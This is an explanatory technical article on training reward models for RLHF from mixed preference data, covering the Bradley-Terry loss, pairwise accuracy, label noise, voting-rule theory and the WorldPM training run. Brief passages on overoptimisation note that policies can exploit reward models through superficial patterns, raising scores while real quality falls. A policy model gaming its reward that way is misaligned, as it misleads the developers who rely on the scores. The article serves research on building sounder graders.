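# Training reward models on mixed preference data: accuracy, generalisation and stability

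## How a reward model is trained and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, intended to track how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. People compare responses, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. A second language model, the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, which takes far less labelling than having people judge every response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained each policy on about two million sampled responses, using reward models trained on as few as 5,000 human comparisons for a writing-style task and 60,000 for summarisation.

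Reward models are now usually trained on comparisons from several sources. A single training set may include comparisons that favour working code over buggy code, a refusal over dangerous instructions, and a lively paragraph over a flat one, and the model has to rate all of these responses with a single score. Researchers judge how well this works mainly by accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, though it is easy to read too much into small changes in accuracy.

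### From comparisons to a single score

Developers collect comparisons because people find absolute grades hard to give. Ziegler's team noticed early on that labellers struggled to assign consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. Their labellers picked the best of four responses. Most later work uses two, so a preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the choice can also come from an automatic check against a known answer or from another language model.

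An ordinary language model ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has one output. In the usual arrangement, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the network reads the prompt and response together, and the new layer converts the vector of internal values at the last token into the score.

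Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that observed choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If Δ is the score gap, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, then

probability that the chosen response wins = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

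loss for the pair = −log σ(Δ)

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Three gaps show how the loss behaves:

| Score gap Δ | Probability given to the chosen response | Loss | Slope of the loss (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly training on a pair changes the gap between its two scores. The slope is about fifteen times as steep for a pair in the wrong order by one point as for a pair in the right order by three. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even after a pair is in the right order. When similar pairs have conflicting labels, training settles on a compromise gap. Lambert reports that training commonly stops after one epoch (one full pass over the data) to avoid overfitting.

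The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, which is why Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, call such scores meaningful only within one prompt. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, ran an existing reward model over an older public preference set with short responses, and both the chosen and rejected responses received negative scores. The loss had trained the model only to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones, which it still did on average.

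A trained reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the policy diverged from its starting model, partly to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were reliable. Without such a constraint, a policy's score can keep rising while the real quality of its responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

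### Other graders in use in 2026

A model that outputs only a score is now one of several kinds of grader. Developers use rule-based checks when a program can judge the response, by checking the final answer or running unit tests. These checks are deterministic and reproducible, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, but they cover only the aspects of a response that have an unambiguous right answer. Developers use learned graders for everything else. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, divides these into discriminative models, which output only a number, and generative models, which also write a critique.

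Developers disagree about whether reward models that output only a score are still worth using. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has stopped using them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the policy itself now acts as a generative reward model, grading responses to hard-to-verify tasks against rubrics (written lists of criteria). *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models for general training. "Outcome reward model" has several uses, as Lambert notes; here it means a learned model that scores a finished response. The GLM-5 developers value these models for their steady, efficient signals but acknowledge that policies exploit them more easily through superficial patterns. They say generative reward models resist this better but give more variable scores. *Rufus-Air* uses an off-the-shelf Bradley-Terry model in its RLHF stage, though it describes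 the scores as unbounded and noisy.

Grading on open-ended tasks is moving towards written judgements, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rubrics as increasingly the default for these tasks. Rubrics still have the older problem of reducing many criteria to one number, which the paper itself raises as a weakness. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative model to compare each response with a fixed reference and converts the result into a Bradley-Terry win rate, but it still trains on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

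### Mixing by task, by source and by criterion

Preference data can differ in the tasks that the prompts set. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models. It compares correct with buggy code in six programming languages, reference solutions with faulty ones in mathematics, and refusals with harmful compliance, and it also covers ordinary chat. Different tasks can share a standard of judgement, such as preferring correct answers to incorrect ones in both mathematics and code.

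Data can also differ in source, meaning who or what supplied the labels. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built pairs from the forums StackExchange, Reddit and Quora by sampling two answers to a post and treating the one with more net votes as chosen. Forum voters, paid annotators and language-model judges may judge answers to similar questions by different standards, and they make mistakes at different rates.

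Preference data is mixed by criterion when its labels reward different qualities. The classic example is helpfulness and harmlessness. The GLM-5 developers separate basic correctness, task-specific quality, and what they call emotional intelligence (empathy and a natural style). The same pair can receive opposite labels under two criteria without anyone making a mistake. For example, a warm, fluent answer with a wrong date might be preferred for its style but rejected for its inaccuracy. Labels can also reward a quality that the instructions don't mention. In Ziegler's summarisation work, the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the trained policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the researchers also suspected that some labellers used it as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case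 the labels rewarded copying itself.

Studies often vary more than one of these at a time. For example, a developer who adds mathematics pairs with machine-checked answers to a chat set labelled by volunteers changes the task, source and criterion all at once. If accuracy on chat then drops, the developer cannot tell from the drop alone which change caused it.

### What pairwise accuracy counts

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. A model that orders 350 of 500 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 70%, and random guessing gives 50%. Some newer tests use another format. For example, most sections of RewardBench 2 set one correct response against three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% and the results are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy.

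Accuracy also depends on the test data. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it relative to a particular set of prompts and distribution of response pairs. They warn that a benchmark figure may mislead when the policy being trained faces other prompts or writes responses unlike those in the benchmark.

Even on well-chosen pairs, accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores. A pair that the model gets right by 0.01 counts the same as one it gets right by 3, and the same is true of errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares two reward models with the same base model and training set, one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the other with a loss for graded preferences. On the pairs they got wrong, the Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong response higher by an average of 3.827 and the other model by 0.501, a far bigger difference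 than the one in accuracy. Part of that difference could reflect smaller scores overall, because raw gaps depend on the scale of a model's scores. One section of RewardBench 2 takes gap size into account, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if its scores separate right answers from wrong ones by more than they separate right answers from one another.

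Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration. When a calibrated model gives one response a 0.8 probability of being preferred, it is right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across bins. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a two-parameter rescaling of its model's score gaps on half of a test set and found an error below 3% on the other half. Accuracy rose to 87% when only pairs with a gap above 0.2, roughly half of them, were kept. Larger gaps therefore indicate more reliable predictions, at least in that model, though the gaps had to be rescaled to give calibrated probabilities. Good calibration doesn't show that the labels are good. In one experiment in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), calibration error fell as the researchers added label noise, perhaps because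 contradictory labels keep a model from becoming too confident.

Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, but the loss also depends on the size of the gap, so the loss can rise during training while accuracy stays the same. If a model orders 70% of test pairs correctly and 30% incorrectly, all with a gap of one point, its average loss is 0.61. Tripling every score leaves accuracy at 70% but raises the loss to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by scoring every response the same. A rising test loss therefore does not establish that a model has become worse at ordering pairs.

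### The ceiling set by label noise

Test labels contain errors and disagreements of their own, and these cap the accuracy that any model can show. If a fraction f of the labels has flipped at random, a model that is truly right on a share a of pairs will appear right on

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

If a quarter of the test labels are flipped, a perfect model scores 75%. A model that is right on 80% of pairs scores 65%: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 from pairs with clean labels, plus 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 from pairs where its error matches a flipped label. The noise also halves the measured gap between the two models, from 20 points to 10.

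Real preference labels are noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling of several older preference test sets between 60 and 70%, and they attribute it to disagreement between annotators. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose among four options, and even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. This rate is for four-way choices rather than pairwise comparisons, but the researchers shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent.

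The rate at which two annotators agree is lower than the ceiling on a model's accuracy. If each annotator errs independently on a quarter of pairs, they agree on 62.5%, but a perfect model agrees with either one on 75%. Under the same assumption, agreement rates of 60% and 75% correspond to ceilings of about 72% and 85%. This may be why several models in the RewardBench results average 74 or 75% on the older preference sets, a little above the stated ceiling. The assumption is crude, because people disagree most about responses of nearly equal quality and hardly at all about serious mistakes.

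RewardBench avoids much of the problem of noisy labels by using pairs with a verifiable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement. The best model in the original results, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 97.3% on reasoning pairs and 74.3% on the older sets. Some of that gap comes from noise in the older sets' labels rather than from the model.

### Sampling error and three kinds of fluctuation

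A reward model's measured accuracy depends partly on which pairs happen to be in the test set. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% on 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points and the usual 95% range is about 4 points either way, so sampling alone can explain a swing of that size. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. RewardBench's subsets vary widely in size. One of the smaller chat subsets has 37 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 7.5 points at 70%, while the summarisation set has 9,000 pairs and a standard error of about half a point.

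Two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different moments in training) can be compared much more precisely if both are tested on the same pairs. Suppose a later checkpoint's accuracy is 3.2 points higher than an earlier one's. If each were tested on its own sample of 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 3 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same 500 pairs, they would get the same result on most of them, and only the remaining pairs would affect the difference. Suppose the later checkpoint gets 28 pairs right that the earlier one got wrong, and 12 wrong that the earlier one got right. The net gain is 16 pairs in 500, or 3.2 points, but its standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers can't calculate this standard error if a study publishes only the two accuracy percentages.

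Agnihotri and Kapoor used the paired approach to measure a policy's accuracy in mathematics, matching results problem by problem. They also evaluated one checkpoint twice and got 74.85% and 73.90%, because their software processed the batches differently each time. Sampling a policy's answers magnifies such differences, but a reward model scores fixed text, so repeating its evaluation should add far less noise.

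When a study reports that accuracy fluctuates, it may mean that accuracy changes between checkpoints of a single run, as each batch updates the weights. It may also mean that accuracy differs between random seeds, where runs share the same data and settings but use a different data order or a different random start for the output layer. Estimating the variation between seeds requires repeated runs, because paired testing on one run does not capture it. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their human evaluations of policies because they had no estimate of the variation across training runs, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty.

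Accuracy can also differ between tasks for one fixed model. Starling-RM-34B, another model in the RewardBench results, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 57.2% on the harder chat section, which contains trick questions and subtly wrong responses. With mixed data, changes in accuracy are worth plotting separately for each task, because if mathematics gains five points while chat loses five, the average of the two stays the same.

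## What theory says about fitting one score to mixed preferences

When labels conflict, the Bradley-Terry loss has a best score gap that depends only on how the labels split. Suppose that a share p of the labels for a pair favour the first response and the rest favour the second, and let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's. The average loss is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))

and its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, so the predicted probability σ(Δ) has to equal p. That gives

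Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the log-odds of p. An even split gives a gap of zero, a 75% majority gives 1.10, and a 95% majority gives 2.94. If the labels are unanimous, no finite gap is best.

### An illustration with correctness and style

In an invented example, response 1 in every pair is correct but plain, and response 2 is wrong but polished. Correctness determines 60% of the labels and style determines the other 40%, and nothing in the prompts indicates which standard applies.

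The loss is lowest when the score gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the model scores the correct response higher every time. On held-out pairs with the same mixture of labels, its accuracy is 100% on the correctness group, 0% on the style group and 60% overall. The average loss at this gap is 0.673, hardly better than the 0.693 the model would get by scoring both responses the same, so getting the sign of the gap right reduces the training loss very little.

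When the split is nearly even, a small change in the labels can reverse the sign of the best gap. The gap is +0.04 if 51% of labels follow correctness and −0.04 if 49% do. That two-point shift takes accuracy on the correctness group from 100% to 0% and accuracy on the style group from 0% to 100%, while overall accuracy is 51% in both cases. Sampling error can also reverse the sign. If the true share of labels that follow correctness is 52% and a developer collects 400 labels, most labels will follow style in about one such sample in five.

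Real datasets also contain pairs in which the correct response is better written, and these pairs reduce the effect. If correctness and writing quality conflict in a tenth of each group's pairs, a flip changes each group's accuracy by ten points.

### When the prompt reveals the criterion

A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can fit two criteria if they apply to different prompts. Suppose all the correctness labels are on history questions and all the style labels are on requests for wedding toasts. Then p is 1 for the history questions and 0 for the toasts, and the model can reach 100% accuracy on both by learning a positive gap for the first and a negative gap for the second. Developers can also supply the missing information by conditioning the model on the task.

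*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion behind a label. The researchers first trained on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Models trained on both parts could infer the criterion from the type of prompt and judge accordingly, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

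They then trained versions of Llama-2-7B on each criterion alone and on both together. They tested each model on held-out helpfulness pairs and on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into complying with harmful requests.

| Training labels | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Share of jailbreak pairs where the harmful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
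| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The combined model scored between the other two on both tests, as a compromise would. But conflict may not explain the whole 4.4-point drop in helpfulness accuracy. The researchers trained the single-criterion models for two epochs and the combined model for one, to equalise the number of training steps, so the combined model saw each helpfulness pair half as often.

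Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, and measured how much of the variation in scores was explained by differences between responses. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop to detect that a dataset mixes criteria nobody recorded.

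### Borda counts

When a prompt has three or more responses, the model must use the same score for a response in every comparison. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each response's score requires its average predicted win rate against the others to equal its average actual win rate. The model can meet this condition and still get individual pairs wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting scores rank responses by their Borda counts, where a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and freedom to give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Zermelo.

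An example from the proofs in *Distributional Preference Learning* has a response A that divides opinion, a response B that most people find acceptable, and a weaker response C. Each row gives the share of labels in which that response wins, and the Borda count counts a response against itself as half a win.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
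| B | 0.40 | – | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | 0.33 |

B gets the highest score because it has the highest Borda count, even though A beats B in 60% of labels. Solving the equations puts B's score about 0.15 above A's. The ranking B, A, C agrees with 63% of labels across the three pairs, while A, B, C would agree with 70%. Minimising the loss therefore does not always give the most accurate ranking, even with unlimited data.

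The order of A and B also depends on C. Without C in the data, A would lead B by 0.405. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which adding near-duplicates of one response can change the scores of the others. They also point out that many developers replace split labels with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win and would put A first. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses that correspond to different voting rules.

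No voting rule can recover how strongly people feel, because comparisons don't record it. Suppose one response is worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the rest, while another is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. When each is compared with an alternative worth 0, the labels split evenly for both, though the first response is worth 1 on average and the second −1. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. In a mixed dataset, a label given because of a dangerous factual error counts the same as one given because of a mild dislike of bullet points.

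Some mixtures have no consistent order. Suppose equal numbers of labels follow three criteria. Correctness ranks three responses 1, 2, 3, style ranks them 2, 3, 1, and brevity ranks them 3, 1, 2. Then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with two-thirds of the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses a cycle with these shares. To match them, each winner's score would have to exceed the loser's by log 2. The three gaps would then sum to 3 log 2, but score gaps around a loop always sum to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score.

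### Which pairs drive the updates

These results describe where training would end up if it ran to completion. How it gets there depends on the gradient, the direction and size of each update. Each labelled pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to the slope of its loss, which has size

1 − σ(Δ)

where Δ is now the chosen score minus the rejected score. This weight is the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome.

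As training proceeds, the pairs that the model already fits lose influence. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs have labels that contradict the general pattern. At the start all gaps are near zero, so those 10 pairs supply 10% of the total weight. Later, when the other 90 have reached a gap of 3 and the 10 have a gap of −1, the 90 pairs contribute 90 × 0.047 = 4.3 and the 10 contribute 10 × 0.731 = 7.3, or 63% of the total. Most of the weight then goes to fitting labels that could be annotation errors, or could record a legitimate minority criterion whose conflict with the general pattern a single score may be unable to resolve.

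Conflicting pairs also keep moving the score after it has reached its best value. In the correctness and style example, 60 labels push the gap up with a weight of 0.4 each and 40 push it down with a weight of 0.6 each, so both sides total 24. They balance only on average, so a batch with a few extra style labels moves the gap down, and the next batch may move it up again. These shifts matter most when the best gap is close to zero.

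The weight is only one part of the size of an update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the other part depends on how far apart the two responses are in the network's internal representation. For the output layer, the size of the gradient is exactly

(1 − σ(Δ)) × (distance between the two representations)

Under a smoothness assumption, the distance sets an upper bound on the gradient in the rest of the network. The researchers checked this by grouping pairs with nearly equal score gaps, and found that gradients within each group still grew with distance. Among RewardBench's categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients.

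One example is a correct program paired with a nearly identical one that contains a logical error. Because the two programs have similar representations, the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. A refusal paired with a harmful answer produces a much stronger update. By the same reasoning, the model could learn a preference faster when two responses differ in layout throughout than when they differ only in one wrong date, even if the labels are equally reliable.

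### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, do not assume that hidden strengths produced the preferences in a dataset. They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the actual label shares. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and pairs that are compared more often count for more. The proportions of the mixture therefore help determine which compromise the model learns.

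More data of the same kind doesn't remove the remaining error. In one simulation, the researchers increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when a single set of scores could explain the preferences, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 when none could. Pukdee and colleagues show that a single score is always enough if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate distributions. They warn that this condition may fail when someone makes one response by editing the other.

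A model trained on a finite dataset learns the scores with some error. It still ranks a pair of responses correctly if the error in the estimated gap between their scores is smaller than the margin, which is the difference between their target scores. Conflicting labels shrink the margin, from 0.405 when labels split 60/40 to 0.04 when they split 51/49.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores that matter at test time. Its definition considers every two score functions f and g that the model could learn, and takes the smallest value of

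(average squared difference between the gaps that f and g give to training pairs) / (variance of f − g across test responses to the same prompt)

If this value is low, two models can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. For example, suppose every training pair contains two correct answers with different layouts. Those pairs give no information about how much weight correctness should have, so the model may fail on test pairs where one answer is wrong.

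The accuracy bound combines the two. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of k or more) − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C grows with the complexity of the model class and shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound suggests that mixing can have opposite effects. A new source that varies a trait missing from the existing data can raise connectivity, while one that applies the opposite standard to the same trait lowers the margin.

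Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on four public datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which strongly emphasise safety, and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), which draws on Reddit. They took 10,000 pairs from each dataset, kept the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed, and trained only a linear output layer. They tested all the models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a broad instruction-following dataset, with labels from an existing reward model. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

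| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better accuracy than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which is consistent with its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy and had the largest margin and second-highest connectivity, but it also had the advantage of matching the test data. The evidence is weak because there are only four datasets, and they also differ in label quality and other ways. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet its accuracy was no lower. The margins come from the trained models' scores because the target scores for real data are unknown. Each model was trained on a single dataset, so the experiment supports the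 account of generalisation but does not test mixtures directly.

### Whether the Bradley-Terry model is necessary

Best-of-N sampling gives the same result after any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. On this basis, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model when only the order matters. They instead split each pair into two examples and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score.

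They compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs with six base models. They labelled the data with an existing reward model, added simulated errors, and judged each trained model by the quality of the responses it selected from 500 candidates. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as the error rate rose towards 38%. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

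All the simulated annotators shared one underlying score and made more mistakes on close pairs. The experiments therefore concern noise around a single standard, and a classifier does not resolve a conflict between standards. In the correctness and style example, the classifier would give response 1 log-odds of 0.405 and response 2 log-odds of −0.405, ranking them in the same order as before. In the three-response example, A, B and C win 60%, 65% and 25% of their comparisons with the others, so the classifier would also put B first. When pairs are chosen at random, a response's overall win rate is essentially its Borda count.

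Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. This is consistent with the importance of margin, since close pairs have small margins and annotators made more errors on them.

The size of the gaps between scores matters, as well as their order, in reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues show that the ideal result of such training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β × score) and then rescales, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β at 10, the 0.405 gap produced by a 60/40 split in the labels multiplies the odds in favour of the majority's response by about 58, so the policy can end up choosing it over the other almost every time.

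### Where large networks depart from the assumptions

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair, but reward models are trained on very few. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset has about N/2 comparisons for N responses, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Most pairs have only one label, so the observed p for each of them is either 0 or 1. A 60/40 split exists only across pairs that the network treats as similar. With repeated passes over the data, the model can memorise individual labels instead of learning the compromise. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) includes a theorem that addresses this problem.

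The theorem also assumes that each score can vary freely, but a network computes all its scores from shared weights. An update on a mathematics pair can therefore change scores on chat, which makes both transfer and interference possible. Pukdee and colleagues allow for shared weights, but their main accuracy bound assumes that the network can represent the target scores exactly. Their test on real datasets also held the representations fixed, whereas reward model training usually changes them.

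Dong and colleagues address representations more directly by dividing the loss above the theoretical minimum into two parts. The first comes from distinctions between responses that the representation discards, and the second from conflicts that no single score can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more conflicts. In their experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This is probably not a basic limit on larger networks. If a richer representation contains the simpler one, it can always match the simpler one's best training loss, because the output layer doesn't have to use the extra detail. The higher totals for richer representations probably came from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect fitting.

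The results about log-odds and Borda counts apply at the minimum of the loss, and Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a neural network reaches that minimum. Training for a single epoch may stop well short of it. For an isolated pair, the distance between the two responses' representations doesn't change the best reward gap, but it does change how quickly training approaches that gap. If training stops early, the model may therefore have learned broad stylistic preferences well and small factual distinctions poorly, even if the labels for both are equally consistent.

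## Training records from a single pass over the data

When a reward model trains for a single epoch, the loss on each new batch comes from preference pairs that have not yet influenced the weights. The training loss therefore estimates the loss on held-out pairs of the same kind, and the model cannot lower it by memorising labels.

If the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) stays constant, the curve also shows how performance depends on the amount of data, because a checkpoint saved after one million pairs is the same model a developer would get by training on only those pairs. Many runs instead lower the learning rate as they go. In a longer run of this kind, the learning rate is still high after one million pairs, whereas a run planned for one million pairs would have ended with a low one, so the two models can differ.

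In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. They typically trained for one epoch at a fixed learning rate. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons and with the logarithm of model size.

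The trends were somewhat more regular when Bai and colleagues trained on one criterion alone. Averaging does not explain this difference, because a weighted average of two straight lines is also straight. Training on one criterion may have affected accuracy on the other, but the curves alone can't establish that. They also found irregular trends on some datasets when training on a single criterion.

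Models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while models trained on both criteria were slightly underconfident, as they ordered pairs correctly more often than their score gaps implied. Predicted probabilities should match the label shares when the loss is at its minimum, so the underconfidence suggests that one epoch ended before the score gaps had grown large enough.

### The WorldPM run

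WorldPM used about a hundred times as much data. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from StackExchange, which they chose after comparing several forums. Each run took 1,536 steps of about 10,000 pairs each. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then stayed constant.

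The data mix many tasks, because StackExchange has large programming and mathematics sites and more than 170 others, but the labels all come from users voting on one another's answers. The run therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer combines criteria as different as helpfulness and harmlessness.

The training loss fell logarithmically, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same amount. Going from 2 million pairs to 4 million, for example, would help about as much as going from 4 million to 8 million. Late in training, each step lowers the loss only slightly, so a developer who looks at a short stretch of the curve could wrongly conclude that the model has stopped improving.

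Large batches make that slow progress easier to see, because the average over 10,240 pairs has about a sixth of the random variation of the average over 256. Wang and colleagues compared batch sizes from 2,500 to 40,000 on the 7B model and found that larger batches gave better models. But they trained for 256 steps at every size, so the model with the largest batch also saw sixteen times as much data as the model with the smallest.

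*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models trained for one epoch and compares batch sizes on closer to equal amounts of data. Its developers used batches of 256 during development and 10,240 for the final runs, and found that the larger size sped up convergence with a negligible effect on performance. Although they changed the learning rate at the same time, their result suggests that much of the benefit in the WorldPM comparison came from the extra pairs.

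### The sudden drop near 12.6 million pairs

About four-fifths of the way through the 72B run, the training loss dropped suddenly and the gradient briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany". They interpret the spike as the discovery of a steep direction in which to lower the loss, and the drop as the model settling into a more general representation of preferences, which might generalise better.

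Some simpler explanations for the drop are unlikely. The model had not seen the pairs before, so it could not have memorised their labels. The learning rate had been constant for over a thousand steps, so a scheduled change in step size did not cause it. Sampling error is also small. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error on a batch of 10,000 pairs is about 0.4 percentage points.

An unusual stretch of data may still explain the event. If several consecutive batches contained easier questions, or many near-copies of earlier ones, the training loss could fall without any change in what the model had learned. A few atypical batches or numerical problems in a large network can also produce a large gradient. Wang and colleagues describe the event in one run of one model, so we cannot tell from their record whether it would happen again with the data in a different order.

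The other results offer little evidence that the model generalised better after the drop. Wang and colleagues do not report a matching jump on their test sets. They also used saved checkpoints to choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt in Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Performance stopped improving at about 10 million pairs, before the drop. Testing checkpoints from either side of the drop on the same held-out pairs would show whether accuracy changed abruptly. Restarting training from the earlier checkpoint with the remaining data reshuffled would show whether the drop depended on particular batches.

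### Three patterns on the test sets

Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve outside test sets during training and sorted the sets into three groups. The adversarial tests pair a good response with one that is well written but flawed. The objective tests have verifiable answers. The subjective tests rely on the judgement of people or a language model.

| Group | Test sets | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
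|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Chat answers with inserted factual errors; off-topic or incomplete responses; misleading responses (3 sets) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective | Code, mathematics, knowledge questions, instruction following (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Weak fall on two sets, rise on some harder ones | Loss falls consistently |
| Subjective | Votes by chatbot users, expert annotations, GPT-4 labels (3 sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

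The most encouraging results for factual accuracy came from the adversarial tests, where models of every size trained only on forum votes became better at spotting factual errors inserted into chat answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models' known tendency to favour polished but faulty answers may come from too little training data.

On the objective tests, the 7B model improved slightly on a set of basic programming problems and on instruction following, but its loss rose on harder sets, including the difficult science questions in GPQA. Wang and colleagues describe the 72B model's consistent gains as emergence, meaning an ability that appears only in larger models. They tested no model between 7B and 72B, so the results don't show whether the improvement begins at a threshold or grows gradually with model size.

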